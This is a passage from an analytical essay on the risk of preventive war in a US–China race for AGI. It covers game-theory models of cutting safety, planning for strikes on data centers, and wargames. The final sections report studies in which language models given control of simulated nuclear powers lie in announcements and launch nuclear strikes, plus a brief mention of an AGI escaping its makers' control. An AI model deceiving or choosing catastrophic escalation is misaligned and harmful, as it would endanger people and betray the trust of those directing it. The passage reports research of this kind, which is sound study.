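Two other RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, examine in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether AGI could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. They do not propose a deterrence scheme. The newsletter Import AI quotes the four variables in their framework: the expected shift in power, the effectiveness of the available ways to stop it, their costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems.

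A state has more reason to attack if it expects the shift in power to be large, fast and lasting. Burdette and Demelash find the odds of attack highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable advantage for whoever develops and adopts it first. If the trailing state could copy AGI within months, an attack would spare it only a brief period of inferiority. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any lead temporary. A country that developed AGI first but took years to put it to use would also give others time to catch up.

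A cyberattack might delay a rival's AI project by weeks and a bombing campaign by years, but a delay is useful only if the attacker can do something with the extra time. Suppose China is three months behind and attacks American data centers, delaying the American project by six months. China would then be three months ahead, and the United States would have the same reason to attack that China had, so one successful attack could lead to a series of them.

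The dangers to the attacker include losses in the operation, the rival's retaliation, and damage to trade and alliances. Between the United States and China, the risk of nuclear war outweighs the rest. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. Writing software in a commercial building looks much less threatening than putting missiles on an island, so a government would also have trouble explaining the attack to its own citizens.

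Governments have sometimes accepted a risk of nuclear war to prevent a shift in power. Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States confronted the Soviet Union over missiles in Cuba. They think a government might accept such a risk again to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, particularly if it could see that the rival's AI was going through an intelligence explosion. But Kennedy had photographs of the missiles, and he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that some advisers wanted. A leader worried about an AI project might not have clear evidence or an obvious equivalent to the blockade.

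Finally, a state is more likely to attack if its leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. A government that expects a stronger rival to leave it alone can accept decline. Britain let the United States overtake it around 1900 without a war, partly because few people in London expected an American attack. A Chinese leader who reads American calls to achieve lasting military superiority through AI has more reason to fear falling behind, as does an American leader who expects China to seize Taiwan.

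Burdette and Demelash's paper later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, which concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. It compares several scenarios and finds that a country is more likely to attack to remain the only one with AGI than to stop a rival from becoming the only one.

This finding is the opposite of the usual fear, that the country behind will strike in desperation. One plausible explanation is that a country with AGI would already know what the technology could do, while a country without it would have to guess whether it was worth a war. The country with AGI might also use it to make the attack easier, for instance by finding a way into its rival's networks that human hackers had missed.

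The closest historical case is evidence against the theory that monopolists attack. From 1945 to 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly. It had few bombs in the early years and could not have been sure of winning quickly, and the public had just come through a world war. A monopoly on AGI might be more useful than those bombs were, since software can run on thousands of machines as soon as it exists. But the state holding it would probably face a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do at the time.

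RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of the research posted by an Argentine defense university, says that not knowing what AGI will do might make the pressure to attack especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing they cannot determine. Because beliefs matter, Import AI concludes that teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but could also persuade them that a preventive attack was worth considering.

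### Attacks on nuclear programs

American officials faced a similar decision in the early 1960s, when China was building its first atomic bomb. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed their discussions in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about preventing a Chinese bomb, possibly by force. Khrushchev showed no interest. Officials also considered air strikes and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

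In 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear program. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the balance of power very little, because the United States would still have overwhelming nuclear superiority. Bombing would probably delay the program by a few years, and American intelligence could not be sure it had found every important site. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation. They added that if they were already fighting China for some other reason, they would look closely at striking its nuclear facilities.

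China tested its bomb a month later. The bomb used uranium, but American analysts had expected plutonium, so a strike based on their assumptions could have missed the most important plant. The predicted disaster did not follow, and within eight years an American president visited Beijing. The planner who expected little change had judged the balance of power better than the president who wanted to act, though nobody could have known in 1964 how events would turn out.

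Israel made the opposite choice on 7 June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. The Israeli government believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. The United Nations Security Council condemned the attack, with the United States voting in favor. Iraq, which was already at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

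The raid succeeded militarily, but its longer-term effect is doubtful. In *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the reactor was poorly suited to producing plutonium for weapons and that foreign technicians and inspectors would have made cheating hard. After the attack, Saddam Hussein began a secret program to enrich uranium instead, with far more money and staff. Only the 1991 Gulf War stopped it, and the inspectors who followed were surprised by its size. An attacked AI project might likewise reappear better funded and harder to detect.

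An attack might also miss anything the rival has moved. The Israeli and American strikes of June 2025 wrecked buildings at Iran's nuclear sites, but in the following months international inspectors could not verify where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. The files of a trained AI model would be even easier to move, since a copy fits on a few disks.

These comparisons make an attack on an AI project look less likely than an attack on a nuclear program. China in 1964, Iraq in 1981 and Iran in 2025 had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and the United States still decided against attacking China. If the United States or China attacked the other's data centers, it would be taking a much greater risk against a less certain threat. Advocates of a strike would reply that a bomb program leads only to a new nuclear power, which others can deter, whereas superintelligence might end deterrence.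 This reply holds only if superintelligence could in fact do that.

### Planning for strikes on Chinese data centers

American strategists have started to discuss the option openly. On 27 August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The study assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and examines how it would affect competition between the United States and China.

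A week later Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reported that Stokes wanted the government to consider attacking Chinese data centers to keep China from reaching AGI. The headline accurately describes what Stokes wants officials to study, but it could easily suggest that he wants them to attack. In the CNAS study, he formally recommends that the government run an exercise to work out when and how it might step in against a Chinese AGI project. He also proposes preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, and opening diplomatic channels with China about AI.

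Stokes discusses military strikes, along with diplomacy, espionage and cyberattacks, as ways to respond to a surprise Chinese breakthrough, and includes strikes before China has completed AGI. Agencies would have to work out which buildings to hit and with what weapons, and weigh the risk of a general war. The French site Developpez, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes the study as calling military strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start assessing what intelligence would justify such measures.

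Other parts of the study weaken the case for a strike. Stokes doubts that AGI would automatically make either country dominant, since the country that had it would still need to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the guiding goal it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. He also warns that AGI's arrival might be "neither discrete nor observable". If so, an American president would have no clear moment at which to order an attack. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr see the same difficulty in MAIM.

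The study's scenario is an attack to prevent a Chinese monopoly, a kind of attack that Burdette and Demelash consider relatively less likely. China would also first have to overtake the United States, which is currently ahead. For now, China is the country that might want to stop a rival's breakthrough, but its public statements contain no comparable discussion of bombing American data centers.

Planning can be prudent, because an exercise might show officials that they could not identify the right targets or that the risk of war was far too high. But a rival cannot tell an exercise meant to rule out an attack from one meant to prepare it. *鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网), called the American proposal extremely reckless and said it used a technology that doesn't exist yet to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. William Hartung, an arms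 analyst in Washington, also condemned the idea of bombing data centers because of what they might do in the future. Chinese officials who took the study as a sign of American policy would have reason to hide and protect their data centers, which would make MAIM harder to sustain.

### Data centers in the Iran war

Iran has already attacked data centers, though not to stop an AI breakthrough. On 1 March 2026, the second day of the American and Israeli campaign, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas* reports that the strikes also cut off power, and that water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iran's state media said the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence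 operations.

Iran's attacks show that a country with inexpensive drones can put large data centers out of action. Brookings notes that such buildings are costly to hide and often physically vulnerable. But we can't infer from the attacks whether a government would strike in peacetime to stop a rival from getting ahead. Iran was already under heavy bombardment, so its strikes could not start a war, and they hit an American company's property in neighboring countries, not in the United States.

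The Modern War Institute reports that security worries have not driven investors out of the Middle East, and that Saudi Arabia and Oman are committing to multi-gigawatt data centers. Most American and Chinese data centers are in their home countries, where an attacker would face much stronger defenses and a much higher risk of retaliation. The institute expects this to protect them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Data centers abroad have less protection, and attacking them might seem less of an escalation. A government that moved its most advanced AI work overseas for cheap energy could therefore make a limited strike more tempting.

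A government already at war would find it much easier to decide to attack its enemy's AI infrastructure. In 1964, President Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked strike on China's nuclear sites but kept the option open in case of war. The most likely occasion today is a war over Taiwan. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Once fighting began, each government could attack the other's data centers as military targets, which would also slow the other's AI program.

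Taiwan's chip factories complicate the decision. American companies depend on them for their best AI chips, while export controls limit what Chinese companies can buy. A war that destroyed the factories might hurt the American AI program more than China's. But the effect would be slow, because existing data centers would keep running and a country with a large stock of chips could continue training models for some time. A Chinese government that expected an American breakthrough within months could not count on a blockade of Taiwan to prevent it. If it expected the race to last for years, it would have more reason to cut off the supply of chips to stop the United States from pulling ahead.

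## The pressure to field AI before it is safe

A government that fears a rival's AI project can attack it, or it can rush its own systems into use before its engineers know how they will behave. Governments have taken this kind of risk before. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) gives the example of the atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists working on the bomb, calculated that an explosion might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air. His calculation was flawed, but his colleagues went on worrying about a catastrophe until the first test in 1945. They had accepted the danger partly because they feared a German bomb, yet they held the test two months after Germany surrendered.

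Since 2013, researchers have built several mathematical models of this pressure. In some, the race ends when a country finishes building an AI system, and in others when it fields one.

### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work draws on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e is the "enmity" between the teams, or how much each would mind losing.

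If n teams compete and none knows how capable anyone is, including itself, each chooses:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the answer is above 1, they choose complete safety. When μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, two teams have a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster and five teams have an 80 percent chance. If two teams mind losing half as much, the danger disappears. The danger also shrinks as μ grows, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

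More information can make the race more dangerous. A team that learns it is weak compensates by taking risks, and so does a leader that sees a rival close behind. In the example with two teams and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each team learns its own capability, and is the same 67 percent if all capabilities are public. In the public case, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, so it takes less care when its lead is narrow.

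### When the country behind cuts corners

The teams in Armstrong's model decide only once, so they cannot hold a system back until they understand it better. Stafford and colleagues model two states that can. Each state's knowledge grows over time, partly by chance, through three levels, and at the third the technology is completely safe. At any point a state can wait, field the most powerful version it knows how to build, or field a weaker version that it understands better. A state gets 0 if it wins and −e if it loses, and a disaster gives both sides −1.

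A simplified calculation shows when the state that is behind will gamble. Let e measure how bad losing the race would be for that state, from 0 (no worse than winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). Suppose it expects to lose if it waits, while rushing gives it a 30 percent chance of winning and a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. Rushing is then the better choice if e is above 0.25. If weaker technology cuts its chance of winning to 2 percent and the risk of disaster stays the same, e must be above 0.83. The most dangerous laggard is therefore one that badly wants to win and has a fair chance. The danger may fall once it catches up, because it can then get the same performance from a version it understands better.

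This is the opposite of the danger in Armstrong's model, where a close race makes the leader careless. Stafford and colleagues find that closing the gap increases the risk when enmity is moderate or the laggard is weak, and reduces it when enmity is high and the laggard is capable. China, a few months behind by public measures, is certainly capable. Whether enmity is high enough depends on how much worse each government thinks losing would be than winning, which nobody has measured.

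They also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, with an enmity of 0.3, both states field their most powerful versions at every stage if each attempt has less than about a 17 percent chance of causing a disaster. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard waits. Above 20 percent, the leader waits too, and the states field only weaker versions if the laggard catches up. Engineers who cut the risk of an attempt from 21 to 16 percent could thus make a disaster more likely overall. But when enmity is high, states are more likely to be using their riskiest versions already, and then making those versions safer helps. Reducing enmity never increases the danger in this model.

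### How a small change can make restraint stable

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), reduces the race to a single choice. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI carefully or to race by spending less on reducing risk. One of them is certain to get AGI first. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the careful country's chance falls to x. The first country gets A and the second gets B. If at least one country races, both also lose c, which represents the harm from accidents, misuse and conflict.

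Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25 percent. Racing against a careful rival raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 75 percent. That is worth a quarter of the difference between the two prizes, or 2. Racing against a careful rival pays if this gain is greater than the cost:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

The table gives one country's payoffs for three sets of numbers.

| | First prize 10, cost 1.5 | First prize 10, cost 2.5 | First prize 7, cost 1.5 |
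|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 | 4.5 |
| It races, rival is careful | 6.5 | 5.5 | 4.25 |
| Both race | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3 |
| It is careful, rival races | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

With the first set of numbers, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 4.5 each, although they would get 6 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. If the shared cost rises from 1.5 to 2.5, or the first prize falls from 10 to 7, a country with a careful rival does best to be careful too, so neither gains by breaking an agreement to be careful.

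But racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, so this is the trust dilemma, or stag hunt, that Katzke and Futerman described. With a cost of 2.5, a country should hold back only if it is more than 80 percent sure that its rival will too. With a first prize of 7 and a cost of 1.5, it must be more than 83 percent sure. As in Schelling's game, two governments that both prefer restraint can still fail to achieve it.

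In November 2026, the law scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. This holds for the stag hunts in the table if each government trusts the other enough, but not for the prisoner's dilemma. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. That confidence seems to be lacking. Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026), in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, think that neither country is ready to slow down, though they see plenty for the two to discuss.

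Martin and Kelly's conclusion would hold even without trust if a second racer added as much danger as the first. RAND's model leaves this out, because it counts the same harm whether one country races or both do. If that harm doubled from 2.5 to 5 when both raced, a country facing a racing rival would get 1 by racing and 1.5 by being careful. Restraint would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. According to the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, both sides may instead prefer a race to a pause if a catastrophe is very unlikely and the benefit of winning is greater than the harm of losing.

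The table also treats the two countries as identical, but the United States is ahead of China. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any agreement on the pace of AI that would keep it permanently in second place. The leader could offer something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries. They find that when the rewards of being ahead are high, the bargain works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

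### Playing more than once

Governments can revise their choices every year. Abraham and colleagues also examine a longer game in which AGI may arrive in any round, and both countries earn returns from ordinary AI until it does. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing alone is worth 0.5 more than mutual restraint. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, restraint is stable as long as careful development earns about 0.06 a year more than racing in the meantime. If the chance is 50 percent, careful development has to earn 0.5 a year more. A government that believes AGI is very close therefore has less reason to hold back. It is doubtful that careful development would earn more, since customers often reward the company that releases a better model first.

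Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also published by RAND, is less hopeful about repeated play. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. He then adds repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, the spread of the technology, and AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend.

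Repeated interaction lets a country punish a rival that breaks an agreement, but it also gives each side more opportunities to do harm. Punishment is useful only if a country can tell that its rival has cheated.

### Deploying at an expected loss

In RAND's model, restraint is stable if the shared harm is large enough. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, concludes instead that the size of the catastrophe does not affect a country's decision whether to deploy first.

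Suppose a working AGI is worth 100 to the country that deploys it first and nothing to the other. The first country gives up 10 to deploy it, and there is a 50 percent chance that it goes wrong and each country loses 300. The first country can expect 50 − 150 − 10, or −110, and the second can expect −150. If neither deployed, both would get 0. But a country that is certain its rival is about to deploy loses less by going first. The expected loss of 150 is the same whichever country deploys, so it would not change this decision even if the catastrophe were ten times worse.

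Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of prizes in which countries deploy at an expected loss. In this example, it runs from 20 to 320. A worse catastrophe widens the region by raising only its upper limit. An article for the Lowy Institute describes the result as pressure to launch "an unfinished, unsafe AGI system" just to keep the rival from deploying first. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that waits can expect to survive, so the prospect of a more destructive war makes both sides more cautious.

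The effect is stronger if each government trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. If a government thinks its own system is ten percentage points less likely to go wrong than its rival's, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 300, that belief adds 30 to the advantage of going first. Both governments can believe their own system is safer, but at least one of them must be wrong.

Tan's result depends on treating the rival's acceleration as given, which he acknowledges is the main difference from RAND's model. If the rival might wait, the catastrophe no longer cancels out of the comparison between going first and waiting. In the example, going first is worth −110, while waiting is worth −150 multiplied by the chance that the rival deploys. Waiting is better unless that chance is above 73 percent. If the catastrophe were a loss of 1,000, waiting would be better unless the chance were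 above 92 percent. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter a government that is unsure what its rival will do.

This also weakens Tan's claim that a limited disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race. A disaster that frightened both governments might lead each to expect the other to pause. Tan notes that the race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of catastrophe, as his model predicts. But it would also have sped up if governments and companies had thought the danger was small.

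One of his remedies is to share the prize. If the second country were guaranteed half of it, deploying first would be worth −135 and waiting −125, so neither country would want to deploy first. Inspections would help less, because they would calm both sides while AGI was far off, but a country that saw its rival about to finish might rush to deploy its own system before it was ready.

### A prize that nobody has measured

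All these models depend on a value for how much better it is to be first than second, and none of the values comes from measurement. Armstrong and colleagues set the value of success at 1 and let enmity vary. Abraham and colleagues represent the payoffs with the letters A and B. Tan sets the second country's share close to zero because he expects AGI to let the first country dominate every field.

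A large estimate of AI's total value does not show that countries have a reason to race. Abraham and colleagues cite an estimate that AI could be worth up to $25.6 trillion a year to the world economy. But their condition for racing depends on the difference between the prizes for coming first and second, so if both prizes grew by the same amount, neither country would have more reason to race. They acknowledge that the second country might do better by learning from the first one's work, which would remove the reason to hurry.

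An article in Lawfare argues that the race between the United States and China has no finish line and that a temporary lead brings only minimal rewards, because rivals have always copied new weapons and can copy software even faster. The only lasting way to win, it adds, would be to use the lead to disable the rival permanently. If so, fielding AI first would be decisive only for a country willing to attack its rival, and Tan's assumption that the second country gets nothing implies that the first would attack it.

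The models may still describe leaders who believe in the prize. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, accept that AI may be unable to shift the balance of power dramatically, but warn that adversaries who see American AI as a severe threat may be more likely to take extreme preventive action. They suggest the United States show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. This could make the prize look smaller to rivals, even if nobody knows its real size.

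### Is fielding AI like mobilizing?

Governments in July 1914 usually noticed even secret preparations within a day, but a military may begin using an AI system with nothing more visible than a software update. A rival that sees no change has no particular moment at which to panic, but it also cannot be sure that nothing has happened. Armed forces do announce contracts and boast about their new systems, but these announcements reveal little about how much officers rely on the systems.

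An army can switch off an AI targeting program in minutes, far faster than anyone could have rerouted the trains of 1914. Withdrawing it becomes harder once the army has reassigned the staff who used to do the work and expects the enemy to keep its own program running. Only the most extreme system, such as an AGI that escaped its makers' control, would be impossible to withdraw. The models of AI races mostly describe that extreme, because in them the race ends when someone wins or causes a disaster.

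The largest difference between an AI race and the mobilizations of 1914 is the time available to respond. Under Germany's war plan, every day of Russian mobilization mattered, whereas a country whose rival fields a better AI system usually has months to respond, and needs them for testing, purchasing and training. An AI race is therefore closer to the years before 1914, when Russia's army program alarmed Berlin, than to the last week of July 1914. Each government is under pressure to skip tests, and that pressure can build up without a crisis.

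Whether fielding an AI system threatens a rival's forces depends on what the system does. Software that tracks missile submarines could endanger the rival's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack as soon as it worked, but software that schedules repairs poses no direct threat. An unready system also endangers the country that uses it. Stafford and colleagues mention that aviation accidents killed more than 15,000 people on American soil during the Second World War, as the armed forces rushed new aircraft into service. They find that the pressure to cut corners is much the same when an accident harms only the state that caused it. But a rival has less to fear from a weapon that mostly hurts its owner, and may even welcome its use.

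Fielding AI most resembles mobilization when the systems are already in place and a government changes how they operate. During a confrontation, a navy could let its autonomous boats fire without human approval, or a missile force could start acting on warnings that its officers used to check. Such an order could take effect within hours and immediately threaten the other side's forces. If the rival found out, it might feel it had to do the same before the next encounter, with no time to test whether its own systems were ready.

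## What wargames and simulated crises show

Wargames let researchers study such decisions without waiting for a real crisis. Players take the roles of leaders, and an umpire or a set of rules determines what happens after each move. In many recent games the players are language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. A game tests the popular explanation of 1914 only if its players would rather have peace but think moving second would be disastrous. If attacking benefits a player whatever the other side does, an attack may show only that the player wanted to win.

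### Falling behind in an AI race

Intelligence Rising, a game that academics have been developing since 2019, comes closest to simulating an AI race. Players act as government leaders and company executives as AI becomes more powerful. The developers published their findings in 2024, after 43 games over four years. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the companies generally ended up racing, and they stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI".

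These players attacked because they feared that a rival would field AI first, not because they thought it was about to attack them, so their attacks were preventive. People can evidently choose such an attack in a game that offers many other options. We can't infer from this how often real governments would do so, because a player who orders a strike doesn't have to live through the retaliation. The game's facilitators also found that disrupting the supply of chips slowed AI development without stopping it, and made the rivalry less stable.

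RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises ask participants how the US government should respond to the arrival of AGI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they took AGI to be. Those who believed AGI would give the first mover an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures.

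The theory of the cult of the offensive would predict this, since a belief in moving first left less time for deliberation. However, the participants arrived with their beliefs, and people who like forceful policies may also be quicker to see a first-mover advantage. In that case, the belief did not cause the advice.

Random assignment would solve this problem. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, used it in crisis games in early 2023. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes how experienced national security officials and analysts received different information about how far a rival had built AI into its forces. In a similar trial, researchers could tell half the players that the first AGI would be decisive and the other half that rivals would copy it within months.

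### Scripted accidents and attacks around Taiwan

Games about military AI more often examine accidents. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes RAND's early game with autonomous forces. Players changed how much autonomy their systems had to signal resolve, and the speed of the machines then caused escalation the players had not intended. This resembles Scharre's flash war more than a leader's decision to strike before the enemy does. Wong and colleagues recommended that armed forces evaluate how far new systems, and new ways of using them, could escalate a conflict.

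The Hoover Institution at Stanford University ran a game called AI Gone Awry from August 2023 to November 2024. In *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas asked people from government, the military, industry and universities how to use a new AI tool as China and the United States moved toward a confrontation over Taiwan. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist describes playing a Chinese general in a Hoover game. The Chinese team was cautious with its AI-enabled system, but a few days later it malfunctioned, fired on an American ship and killed American soldiers. American ships began joint patrols with Taiwan's navy. The team then received intelligence that President Trump was close to announcing an alliance with Taiwan and basing troops there.

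The malfunction was scripted, so the game cannot show how likely one is. It illustrates how an accident could leave a government with limited time to act. A Chinese government that expected American troops on Taiwan would have a reason to act before they arrived, even if it did not expect the United States to attack. This motive is closer to Germany's fear of Russian rearmament than to its fear of Russian mobilization.

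In July 2026, members and staff of two US House committees took part in another Taiwan exercise, at CSIS. They considered how to respond to AI-backed Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure, according to Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026). China had already attacked, so the exercise was about retaliation. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) describes a December 2023 game that compared a team of people with an AI system, each playing America's National Security Council. Both faced a China that kept increasing the pressure, so this game also left out the question of who would start the conflict.

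### Language models told that hesitation is fatal

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London put language models in charge of rival nuclear powers for 21 games. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which the companies have since replaced with newer ones. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. Each side also announced what it was going to do, and could lie. To represent accidents, the simulation occasionally made a player's move more extreme than intended.

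One of Payne's seven scenarios, "First Strike Fear", gives players a direct reason to preempt. They are told that the enemy may launch a nuclear attack within hours and that the side that strikes first "will likely survive and dominate". In the game between Gemini and GPT-5.2, Gemini deliberately launched an all-out nuclear attack on the fourth turn. GPT-5.2 chose a final warning one step below such an attack, but a simulated accident turned the warning into an all-out attack. Claude doubted the intelligence. It began its game against Gemini by ordering its forces back to their starting positions, and eventually won.

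Gemini's attack looks like preemption from fear, and its written reasoning included the claim that the window for preemptive action was closing. But the briefing contained that claim in nearly the same words. Gemini accepted the premise and Claude questioned it, but neither model had to identify the danger itself.

The briefing also described an advantage to striking first that the rules mostly did not provide. Both sides' moves took effect at the same time, and the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap. If neither side had won outright by the deadline, the one with more territory won. Escalation therefore helped a player whether or not the other side posed a threat. This may be why no model chose any of the eight listed concessions, a result that Payne finds puzzling. He suggests that training may discourage models from giving in, or that they treat every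 concession as ruinous to their reputation.

GPT-5.2 played very differently against other models when games had deadlines. It lost all four games without a deadline and seldom used nuclear weapons in them, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline and used nuclear weapons in all eight. In one of these, the side ahead after turn 15 would get all of the disputed mineral deposits. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn and used a tactical nuclear weapon, writing that the alternative was "certain strategic defeat". It cited the prospect of a permanent loss rather than the danger of being attacked first. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also had different plots, so he can't attribute the whole change to time pressure.

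In the scenarios about a rising and a declining power, every game produced arguments for acting before the balance shifted. These arguments are weak evidence for the theory of preventive war, because the scenario described the present as the right time for the rising power to act, whereas in Powell's model a rising power has every reason to wait.

The side labeled the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models, which Payne also reports as a modest first-mover advantage. But both sides moved simultaneously, so neither moved first. The margin is too small to mean much, because a fair coin tossed 18 times has about a 41 percent chance of landing heads at least 10 times.

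### A simple game with a reason to attack

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a game with no narrative scenario. Two models each played against a copy of themselves, repeatedly choosing between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as either player attacked. The payoffs ranked the outcomes in the same order as Fearon's gunslingers would. Attacking while the other did nothing was best, followed by peace, then a simultaneous attack, and finally being attacked while doing nothing.

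Chupilkin ran 80 games of this basic version and 80 of each of three variations, using GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, and versions of Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars that began in the first round | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 52 of 80 | 51 of 52 | 27 of 52 |
| Three players | 65 of 80 | 59 of 65 | 51 of 65 |
| Known length of ten rounds | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 | 52 of 80 |
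| Players can send messages | 34 of 80 | 33 of 34 | 7 of 34 |

Almost all the wars in the basic version began in the first round, before either side had done anything alarming, so they were not spirals in which each side's precautions frightened the other. The models also differed greatly in how often they went to war. GPT-5 did so in 96 percent of its games across all versions, while Sonnet never did in the basic version.

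The models' written explanations express both fear and ambition. In a three-player game, GPT-5 wrote that attacking would bring the best outcome if the others held back and avoid the worst if they did not. Both statements are true under these payoffs, so the choice to attack cannot show which one mattered.

Chupilkin classified 28 percent of the explanations in the basic version as precautionary or preemptive, but this figure does not measure the share of attacks that came from fear. A game that stayed peaceful for all ten rounds produced twenty explanations, while a game that ended in the first round produced two. As a result, the games that ended in war made up 65 percent of all games but supplied only about 16 percent of the explanations.

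When players could send messages, wars in which both sides attacked fell from 27 to 7, while one-sided attacks hardly changed, going from 25 to 27. Nearly all the difference appeared in the first round, before players could read each other's messages. This makes it doubtful that the messages worked by calming mutual fear, even though that would explain why they did little to stop a player who wanted to exploit the other. The prospect of cooperating later may have made the models less likely to attack, or a prompt that mentions messages may sound more peaceful.

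Some players did use the messages to deal with surprise attack. In one game, GPT-5 proposed that any player who wanted to end the peace should say so a round in advance. The proposal resembles Schelling's padlocks, since each side would give up the ability to surprise the other. But it was not binding, so a player that wanted to attack could have ignored it.

Schelling's original game, in which both players prefer peace, would better distinguish fear from ambition as a motive for attacking. Researchers could tell players the chance of being attacked and vary it. A player that attacked at 10 percent would be reckless or aggressive, while one that attacked only once the chance reached about 50 percent, the threshold in Schelling's example, would be responding to the danger.

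### Earlier studies and newer models

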